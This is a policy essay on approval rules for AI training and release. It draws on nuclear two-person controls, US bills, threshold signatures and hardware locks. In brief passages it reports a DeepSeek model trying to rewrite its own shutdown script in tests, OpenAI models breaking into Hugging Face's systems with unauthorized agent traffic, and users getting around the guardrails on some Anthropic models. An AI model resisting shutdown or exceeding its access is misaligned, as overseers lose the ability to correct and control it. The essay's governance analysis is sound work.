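Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval. The claim came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some had used an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

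Kokotajlo also said the joint board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it learned of the tests. Microsoft replied that the first public release based on GPT-4, in early 2023, had gone through a safety review.

OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident, the journalist Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2025. An employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not brought it up. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

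The requirement for the joint board's approval rested on a promise rather than a physical control, because Microsoft already had a copy of the model that it could run. The arrangement was therefore more like Britain's agreement with the United States about bombers on British airfields than like a dual key.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's board knew before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Toner said in 2024 that the board was not told in advance and learned of the launch on Twitter. Altman disagreed, saying that he had discussed release plans with the board, that the underlying model had been available to developers for months, and that nobody had expected the product to take off. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, added that an outside review had found that the board's later decision to dismiss Altman did not stem from concerns about product safety.

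Both accounts could be true, because the directors may have known about plans to release models of this kind without knowing that a chatbot would go online that week. The outside review does not settle what they knew, since it was about why the board dismissed Altman a year later. Toner complained that management had not informed the board, which is different from ignoring a vote, but a board needs to know about a decision to be able to reverse it.

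Reviewers can also have too little time to assess a release before approving it. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Once a company has announced a date, launching becomes the default, and a reviewer who asks for more time has to justify the delay.

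### Decision registers and override counts

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies keep a register of consequential decisions. Before acting, a company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named, but the names of challengers would stay confidential. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

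A register would have helped in the cases above. Toner could have looked up whether the joint board had approved the three improvements, and a missing entry for India would have been evidence of a skipped step. The proposed register would also include earlier decisions, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand why it mattered until an audit in July. An entry in May would have named someone responsible for following it up, though it would not have shown them why the traffic mattered.

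OpenAI already does part of this. It records the advisory group's recommendations and reasoning, lets employees request a summary, and publishes the reasons for major deployment decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask for a named decision-maker, a date, a measurable number, and a stop that the company has used or tested. OpenAI can cite its chief executive, a dated framework, and the September pause. It has published how long it took to detect and stop that incident, but its framework doesn't require it to publish how often the chief executive rejects the advisory group's advice.

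The historical argument for starting with a register is weaker. The paper lists fifty older checks, from juries to stock exchange circuit breakers, and claims that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. Yet the list includes missile inspections under a US-Soviet treaty, which neither country could have started alone, and bank capital rules that an international committee negotiated. The examples were chosen to illustrate the paper's principles, and the paper concedes that the list is not evidence that any of the checks would work for AI.

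They also ask hospitals, banks and other companies that use AI to name a person who can overrule the system and to count how often that person does so. The count is easy to misread. Suppose a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors and wrongly overrules 1 percent of the correct answers will overrule the system in about 5 percent of cases. A reviewer who overrules 5 percent of cases at random will have about the same count but will catch only about 5 percent of the errors.

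The paper notes a similar problem with counting stops, since many stops can mean vigilant supervision or poor work earlier on. It favors counting the decisions that changed after a challenge. That number has the same weakness, because a company could raise it by submitting proposals it expects to revise. A low number of rejected recommendations at OpenAI would be just as ambiguous, because the advisory group might be persuasive or might recommend only what it expects the chief executive to accept.

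Airports measure attention more directly by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A hospital could similarly mix cases with known errors into a reviewer's work and count how many errors the reviewer catches. An AI company could give its advisory group a safety case with a deliberate flaw before any launch date depends on the group's review.

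## Approvals held outside the company

Almost everyone who approves a release under these company procedures works for the developer or sits on its board, and they mostly rely on evidence that its staff produced. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI executives have proposed also requiring approval from someone outside the company. In most of these plans, the outsider is a government. In others, rival developers or several states would decide together, or the chips would not run a large training job until several parties had signed for it.

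### Government approval

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals on frontier models that members of the US Congress had put forward by the start of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over when a developer has to wait for permission.

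Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Before Trahan revised it in November, it would have required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

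The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. They would test a model both before staff used it and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

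| Proposal | Who holds the outside key | Where it applies | Who examines the model | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator | Before release | Independent verification organizations | The model stays unreleased |
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department regulator | When the government finds a model dangerous | Independent verification organizations | The release goes ahead |
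| SAFE AI Act draft | The commerce secretary | Before release, with testing before staff use | Government evaluators inside the company | A model that meets the standards goes ahead |
| Amodei's plan | The government | Before risky training, and before a much stronger model helps build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside the company | The wait runs out and work continues |

The last column is inferred from who has to act under each plan. A deadline in the final text could reverse it, for example by treating an application as approved if the regulator took too long.

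Under American drug law, a company can start a human trial 30 days after it files an application unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell a new drug until the agency approves it. The agency's silence therefore permits a small, supervised trial but blocks a national launch. An AI law could similarly allow limited testing unless a regulator objects, and require approval for an open-weight release.

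The default matters most when the regulator is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a government gate is only as binding as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, allows. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and each review occupies a team for six weeks. Three teams can complete 26 of the 30 reviews. The other four models are still waiting at the end of the year if release requires approval, but are released unreviewed if silence counts as consent. Developers would want a well-funded regulator under the first rule, but might not mind an underfunded one under the second.

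### What the outside key-holder sees

A government reviewer who reads only the developer's test results can make the same mistake as the developer. The SAFE draft reduces this risk by having officials run their own tests. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verification organizations, whose independence depends largely on who chooses and pays them.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan then randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and subjected their work to spot checks. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report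 falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their emissions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013).

Anthropic has proposed a weaker protection. In October it pitched Congress a confidential draft bill that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This rule would stop developers from directly rewarding a favourable report, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to please them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

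Government evaluators can grow close to the people they watch, too. An official who spends years in one company's offices may start to share its assumptions and may hope to work there. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, though they would be less familiar with each company's systems.

### Release is a late step

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were undergoing an internal evaluation, so a regulator with the power to block only public releases could not have blocked that evaluation. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, raised this gap in a letter to Senate leaders that Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others also signed. The signatories complained that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and asked for models to be examined before internal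 as well as external deployment.

The SAFE draft covers internal deployment. It would also let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Amodei's waiting period addresses a similar danger more narrowly. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, and each had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with its successor, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most a third to a half. The true delay would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. The wait mainly gives someone time to examine the new model before its work is built into the next. If nobody is ready to examine it, the wait delays the company and adds little safety.

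### Emergency stops

Some proposals would let an official stop a model already in use. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Markey–Lieu bill on nuclear first use, introduced a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). The SAFE draft would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

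Letting one official stop a model makes sense for the same reason as letting one engineer stop a training run. But a national government can misuse the power in ways an engineer can't, for instance by threatening a company that has displeased it. To guard against this, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

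These conditions also make dangerous models harder to stop. An official with good evidence of a serious danger would have to allow the release if they could not show that the danger was imminent. That may be tolerable for a hosted service, but not for open weights, which nobody can recall.

### What applies without a new law

None of the three proposals was law on 4 December 2026. The current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next one. In 2025, senators proposed requiring developers to meet safety criteria set under a Department of Energy programme before putting an advanced system on the market (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). In September 2026, another group was negotiating a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override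 state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The government already has some influence over releases. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before deployment. But the same month, after researchers found that users could get around the safety guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it would need licences to export them (Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026)). A company that knows the government can restrict its exports may not feel free to decline a voluntary review. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing regime as in effect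 formalizing what the administration already does. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

State governments could hold further keys. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws, and Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE plan "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If several states required their own approval, a developer releasing one model nationwide would need all of them, so the strictest state would in practice decide. This would increase false refusals, but it would also leave a working check if the federal regulator were weak or too friendly to the industry.

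### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Capture means a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to oversee. A company can gain from strict rules if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't, or from lax rules that look strict.

Amodei's plan could raise costs for smaller rivals, since a large company can more easily afford risk assessments, but its most burdensome parts would fall on whoever had the strongest models. The government could stop Anthropic from using its frontier model to help build the next one, whereas a start-up has no such model to restrict. The objection that the plan hurts rivals would be more convincing if small developers had the same duties, or if a newcomer that caught up with the leaders had to wait longer than they did.

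The October draft gives better reason to suspect the other kind of capture. It combined narrow grounds for blocking a model with evaluators that developers could pay, and it would have overridden some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that these were "sensible policies" the company had openly advocated since June. Narrow grounds can also be defended in good faith, because they limit political interference. But they would leave Anthropic freer than any of the three proposals in Congress would.

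ARI and its co-signatories would let the government, not the companies, set mandatory standards. Schiff (2026) draws a similar lesson from social media in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, blaming Congress for leaving technology companies to regulate themselves. He also says he is glad the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation, which is reasonable because a rule can be good for the public even if a company with an interest in it suggested it. But a regulator without enough experts of its own would have to ask the companies what standards to set, and they could then shape the rules without doing anything improper.

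### Joint decisions and irreversible steps

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a world in which a single project develops artificial general intelligence instead of several competing companies. The paper proposes a board that would make reversible decisions by simple majority and irreversible ones by supermajority.

Suppose the board has nine members. Each votes for a bad proposal 20 percent of the time and for a good one 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If approval requires five votes, the board approves 2 percent of bad proposals and rejects 2 percent of good ones. If approval requires seven, the board approves 0.03 percent of bad proposals but rejects 26 percent of good ones.

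The second rule is a poor choice for a decision that the board can reverse next month. It makes more sense for an irreversible decision such as a release, because supporters of a rejected proposal can always submit it again. If they resubmitted a bad proposal every month for a year, and members judged it afresh each time, the chance of at least one approval would be 21 percent under a simple majority and about 0.4 percent with seven votes required. Under the stricter rule, a good proposal would fail three times in a row less than 2 percent of the time, so the rule would usually delay it rather than block it for good.

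Real members would not judge the same proposal afresh every month. Someone who misunderstood it in January would probably still misunderstand it in February, so repeated votes would lead to fewer unsafe approvals, and correct fewer wrong rejections, than if members started afresh each time.

Somebody also has to classify decisions as reversible or irreversible. If a simple majority can do this, five members who want to publish a model's weights can first vote to call publication reversible. The project could prevent this by listing the irreversible decisions in advance and requiring a supermajority to change the list. Some decisions would still be hard to classify. Giving a model to a few partners is reversible only until one of them leaks it, and waiting can be irreversible if a rival project outside the board's control gets ahead.

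If the members represent states, they will probably vote in blocs. On a nine-member board with five members from one alliance and four from its rivals, a simple majority rule lets the alliance decide alone. Requiring seven votes means neither side can act without the other, as in a dual-key system. Each side would then have reason to exaggerate or hide evidence, so the board would need inspectors whom both trusted.

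### The antitrust obstacle

Competing companies could in principle create such a board themselves, but doing so might be illegal. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders entered an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

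US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Saying similar things in public is not by itself an agreement, and the courts generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The suit therefore looks weak where it concerns calls for regulation. A board on which OpenAI could vote to delay Anthropic's next model would be much riskier, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they sell.

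AI developers who agree on safety limits might still violate antitrust law, even if they mean well. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low-priced engineering endangered the public. The court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful, and said that this was an argument for Congress. AI developers could distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed on a specific safety test rather than a general slowdown, but relying on that distinction would be risky.

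Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about what the Justice Department was likely to do, but it would not stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing.

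A law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer would avoid most of this difficulty, since no company would have to reach an agreement with its rivals. This is a practical reason to give the key to a government, even for people who would trust a board of experts from the companies more.

### Splitting a secret

A developer with its own chips could ignore a board or a regulator, because their decisions are only instructions. Cryptography can build the approval threshold into the system itself, so that a release can't go ahead until enough key-holders have acted.

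The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, called secret sharing, in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point does not. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Three key-holders each receive another point on it:

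- Ana gets x = 1, y = 10.
- Ben gets x = 2, y = 13.
- Chloe gets x = 3, y = 16.

If Ana and Ben compare their points, they can see that the line rises by 3 for each step to the right. Going back one step from Ana's point gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Ana and Chloe can do the same, since their points differ by 6 over two steps. Any two of the three can recover the secret.

Ana alone learns almost nothing, because lines through her point can cross x = 0 at any height. With ordinary numbers, she might guess that some secrets are likelier than others. Real schemes remove this clue by making the numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock. If they wrap at 17, each of the 17 possible secrets fits Ana's point with exactly one slope, and all are equally likely. To require three people instead of two, the designer uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and the same method works for any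 k of n people.

The weakness is that somebody has to combine the shares to use the secret, and that person then knows it and can use it again without asking anyone. If the secret is the key that decrypts a model's weights, the threshold protects the model only until someone first runs it.

### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let several key-holders sign a message together without having to assemble the private key. A digital signature is a number that someone computes from a message with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. In a threshold scheme, each key-holder uses a share of the private key to produce part of a signature, and enough parts combine into a complete signature.

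The line above shows roughly how this works. The secret always equals twice Ana's share minus Ben's, which here is 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. Suppose the message they want to sign corresponds to the number 4. Each multiplies their share by 4, so Ana sends 40 and Ben sends 52. Anyone can then compute 2 × 40 − 52 = 28, which is the secret multiplied by the message, although neither Ana nor Ben has revealed a share directly.

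In this toy version, an onlooker could divide 28 by 4 and learn the secret. Real schemes do the same calculation in a form of arithmetic where multiplying is easy but nobody has a practical way to divide. A signature on one message also can't authorize another, so if the message describes a particular training run, the key-holders have approved only that run.

ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, uses a threshold of this kind to protect a master key that lets computers check whether an internet address is genuine. At least three of seven appointed officers must take part in each ceremony where staff use the key. Having spare officers allows for absences, but not for the failure of equipment they all depend on. In February 2020, a faulty safe forced ICANN to postpone a ceremony by several days.

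### Several signatures for a training run

The 2024 proposal by Sastry and colleagues, which uses PALs as its precedent, would build such a threshold into AI chips. The chips would carry the public key and would not take part in a large run without a valid set of signatures. For example, a company, its government and an international body might each hold a share.

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, published the same year, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers described chips that need a renewable operating licence. The chip would check the licence's signature and stop working at full capacity when the licence ran out. If several parties had to sign each renewal, any party whose signature was essential could halt a long run by withholding it, without sending a shutdown order that somebody might intercept.

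The chip can check who signed and how much computing they allowed, but the signers have to judge whether the run is a good idea.

Sastry and colleagues warned that a veto over training runs is itself a form of power. If approval requires any two of three signatories, A, B and C, all three have equal power. If A's approval is also required, the groups that can approve are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A's refusal would defeat all three groups, B's would defeat only the first, and C's only the second. By the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each voter is decisive, A then has 60 percent of the power and B and C have 20 percent each.

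A signatory with a veto could demand something in return for approving a harmless run, such as access to the model or a concession in an unrelated dispute. A government could use its veto to hold back foreign companies while letting its own proceed. Requiring everyone to sign would give every party this bargaining power, but if one party lost its veto, the others could act together against it. Changing the number of required signatures would not remove the problem, though it could be reduced by publishing a list of permitted reasons for refusal and allowing appeals to someone else.

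In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES, 2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger suggested a more radical form of control, which they called shareable execution control. They imagined splitting a whole program the way secret sharing splits a number, so that any two of three parties could run it together but none could run it alone.

Such a system would protect a model after training as well as during it. A thief who broke into one company would get only an unusable piece. However, the parties would have to compute together for as long as the model ran, and known methods are far slower than ordinary computing. Frontier models already strain the largest data centres, so this slowdown makes the idea impractical for now. A signature on a chip needs checking only occasionally, which takes almost no computation by comparison.

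### What the hardware could do by 2026

By the start of 2026, some of the components existed. Nvidia's data-centre chips check a signature on their firmware before they start, and can produce signed evidence of what software they are running. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built optional software that customers could install to show which country a chip was in. None of these features makes a chip wait for several parties to approve a training run.

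In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple published designs for what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The designs would put a separate processor alongside the AI chip to check that its work followed agreed rules, and seal both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Building this into mass-produced chips would require the cooperation of manufacturers, and Nvidia opposed anything resembling a remote switch. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that attackers could exploit such a mechanism. Strategic Air Command had made a similar argument against putting destruct mechanisms on missiles.

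Even if manufacturers agreed, the lock would cover only new chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the lock. After three years, locked chips would supply seven-eighths of the total. But the older chips would still supply as much as the whole world had when the rule began, and developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power.

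The cryptography can also become outdated during a chip's working life. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency recently urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Simple secret sharing would remain secure despite advances in codebreaking, because a single share contains no information about the secret. Threshold signatures depend on certain calculations being hard, so the chips would need a secure way to switch to a new scheme if the current one were broken. Whoever could authorize that switch could also replace the key-holders, so it would need at least as many signatures as a training run.

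## Which parts of the nuclear practice carry over to AI releases

A person who approves an AI training run or release has a different job from a nuclear launch officer, and specialists disagree about how much the two jobs have in common. In February 2026, two nonprofits, the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. The organizers concluded that the analogy was "informative and incomplete" (Federation of American Scientists, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

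The report does not discuss two-person rules or coded locks. Several participants thought that small agreements, voluntary commitments and regular talks between experts were plausible starting points for AI, but doubted that anyone could build a counterpart to the whole system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. In a paper written for the meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the principle behind one nuclear practice, screening people with access, is sound for AI in sensitive settings, despite lapses in the military's programme. He also wrote that misperception, poor communication and bad incentives caused some of the most dangerous nuclear moments, so technical safeguards for AI would not be enough without a good safety culture.

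Klyman and Piliero (2024) were more sceptical, arguing in *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities. AI has no clear line between civil and military use, many companies develop it, and very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

These are mostly objections to treating AI as a whole like nuclear weapons. An approval rule is much narrower, and some of the differences between AI and nuclear weapons make such a rule easier to use for AI.

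### A launch happens once

A nuclear launch is a single act, whereas an AI company usually deploys a model in stages and can stop between them if something goes wrong. A rule designed for one irreversible decision could require too much approval for steps the company can reverse, and none for the gradual changes that make a system more dangerous.

Some stages of an AI release can't be undone, and a company can save its strictest approval for those. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that does roughly this. It requires separate approvals for offering a model as a hosted service and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

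The same model can pose very different risks as a hosted service and as an open release. About a week before the policy came out, the evaluator Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. People who download the weights can run the model without the guardrails, so the 12 percent figure alone would have helped an approver judge the hosted service but not an open release.

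Staging also helps only if the company is still willing to stop. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, put Kimi K3.1 Pro online on 23 October 2026. The announcement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, said that the company would release the full weights by 4 November. Twelve days of public use might have exposed a problem, but Moonshot would have had to break a public promise to hold back the weights.

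### Companies want to release

Nuclear weapons are almost never used, and anyone who proposes using one has to justify it. AI companies earn their revenue from releases, so the burden of justification falls instead on a reviewer who wants to stop one. The reviewer also sees many requests, most of them harmless. If one model in 30 were too dangerous to release, a reviewer who approved every request without reading it would be right about 97 percent of the time.

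A company or a legislature can reverse the formal default by requiring approval before any release. Commercial pressure would remain, and Panda expects it to encourage companies to rush deployment and cut corners on testing. But the people who resist that pressure could withhold their approval.

Nuclear forces also differ less from AI companies than they seem to. Presidents may have wanted the weapons to stay unused, but Strategic Air Command trained to launch them. The unlock code that Minuteman crews now receive from outside is a strong safeguard partly because it doesn't depend on their attitude to launching. An AI company can copy this by requiring approval from someone whose pay and career don't depend on the release.

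An AI release can usually wait, so its approvers have time to deliberate. A company that delays a month may lose customers, but it can still release the model afterwards. One panellist at the February meeting argued that slowness is useful even in a nuclear crisis, because it leaves time for diplomacy.

Waiting has a drawback if a competitor will soon publish something similar. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A company that withholds the weights of a leading model may therefore gain the world only about that much time. The delay is worthwhile if, for example, software companies use it to fix the flaws that the model can find, but if nobody uses it, withholding the weights mostly postpones the harm.

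### Judging a model instead of checking a code

The hardest difference to address is what approvers are supposed to know. A careful launch crew will almost always match its codes correctly, but an AI approver has to predict what a model will do when millions of people use it. Participants in the February meeting described models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and the science of evaluating them is still at an early stage.

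Companies can replace some of the approvers' judgement with checking by setting the pass marks before testing starts, so that approvers only have to confirm that the model met them. This makes it harder to lower the standard when a launch date is near, but the approvers' decision is only as good as the test.

Suppose five approvers are considering a model that is too dangerous to release. They all rely on one evaluation, which misses this kind of danger 5 percent of the time. When it does, all five read the same reassuring report and approve, so no approval threshold can bring the rate of false approvals below 5 percent.

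If a second evaluation also misses the danger 5 percent of the time, independently of the first, both miss it in 0.25 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If the approvers refuse whenever either evaluation finds a danger, the second evaluation makes false approvals twenty times rarer.

The number of approvals still matters, because people sometimes ignore warnings. Suppose each approver, independently of the others, disregards a warning 10 percent of the time. The rates of false approval are then:

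| Approvals required | One evaluation | Two independent evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 44% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 5.0% | 0.25% |

A company that lets any one of the five approve a release should change that rule before it pays for more testing. Once it requires three approvals, a second evaluation helps much more than requiring two more approvals.

Requiring a second evaluation also makes false refusals more common. If each evaluation wrongly flags 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, 19 percent of safe models will fail at least one. A company with weeks to spare can usually find out which evaluation was wrong.

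Obtaining a second report is easier than making sure it is independent. If the second team borrows the first team's test questions, it may miss half of the dangers that the first team missed. False approvals would then fall only from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, compared with 0.25 percent if the evaluations were independent. The second team therefore needs its own methods and direct access to the model, and it should record its findings before seeing the first team's.

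A careful company also cannot protect the world from a careless one. Suppose five developers each have a model this dangerous, and their approvers always heed warnings. If every developer uses two independent evaluations, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9975⁵, or about 1.2 percent. If one of them uses a single evaluation, the chance rises to 1 − (0.9975⁴ × 0.95), or about 6 percent. If the other four each added a third independent evaluation, that chance would fall by only about one percentage point. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, and the remedy that takes the least extra work is to get the fifth developer to run a second evaluation.

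### Weights are easier to copy than warheads

A company has to watch for copying of its model's weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the originals in place and an inventory would not reveal the theft. An inventory can reveal a missing warhead, since even the six that the Air Force lost track of at Minot were each in only one place.

Before release, large models are hard enough to move that some of the nuclear approach to custody still works. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would take about six hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days. Monitors would have much longer to notice it, so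 a rule requiring two people to approve any copy would be harder to evade undetected.

Developers lose this kind of control once they publish a model's weights. A permissive action link (PAL) still protects a stolen bomb against unauthorized use, but anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards by training it a little further, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and inexpensive. Licence terms don't replace a technical lock. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

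Strategic Air Command chose not to put destruct mechanisms on its missiles. But nobody yet knows how to build a dependable one for open model weights, so any approval has to come before the weights are published.

### A rule binds only its owner's weapons

Each nuclear-armed state controls its own arsenal, and its two-person rules do little about the weapons of other states. American rules, for example, never restrained a Soviet missile crew. Treaties, inspections and alliances have limited the number of nuclear-armed states. As critics correctly point out, many AI developers can act alone, so a two-person rule is no substitute for a treaty. It can still prevent mistakes and thefts inside each company that adopts it.

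A treaty for AI would be harder to write than a nuclear one. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Nuclear inspectors can also look for a defined quantity of enriched uranium or plutonium, but Panda points out that no similar amount of computing power marks a model as dangerous, because data and training methods also matter.

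Rivals can sometimes share a safeguard without agreeing on much else. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared permissive action link (PAL) technology with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, as saying that with competitors "we need to find effectively the permissive action link for AI".

PALs were suitable for sharing because they made unauthorized use less likely without reducing the Soviet leaders' own control. Two-party control over model weights has the same advantage. Every developer is safer if criminals can't steal a competitor's model, and the competitor gives up little by protecting it. Restrictions on release are different because they stop a developer from doing something it wants to do. Companies may copy each other's security measures voluntarily, but they probably won't accept the same limits on release without a law or an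 enforceable agreement.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, as promised (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone could then download them from Hugging Face, so the release could not be undone.

The company had considered at least one danger, and before the release it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to avoid extending what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent.

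Moonshot gave up some of Kimi's hacking ability, but the model it published still has far more than the previous one. Moonshot's best defence is that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. By that measure, Kimi did not give attackers a better free tool.

This argument is reasonable for a single release but makes a poor general rule, because each company can point to the most dangerous model already available, and its own release may then raise the level of danger the next company can point to. DeepSeek's new policy also compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. If the comparison with the downloadable model determines whether a candidate is released, the least cautious developer sets the standard for everyone.

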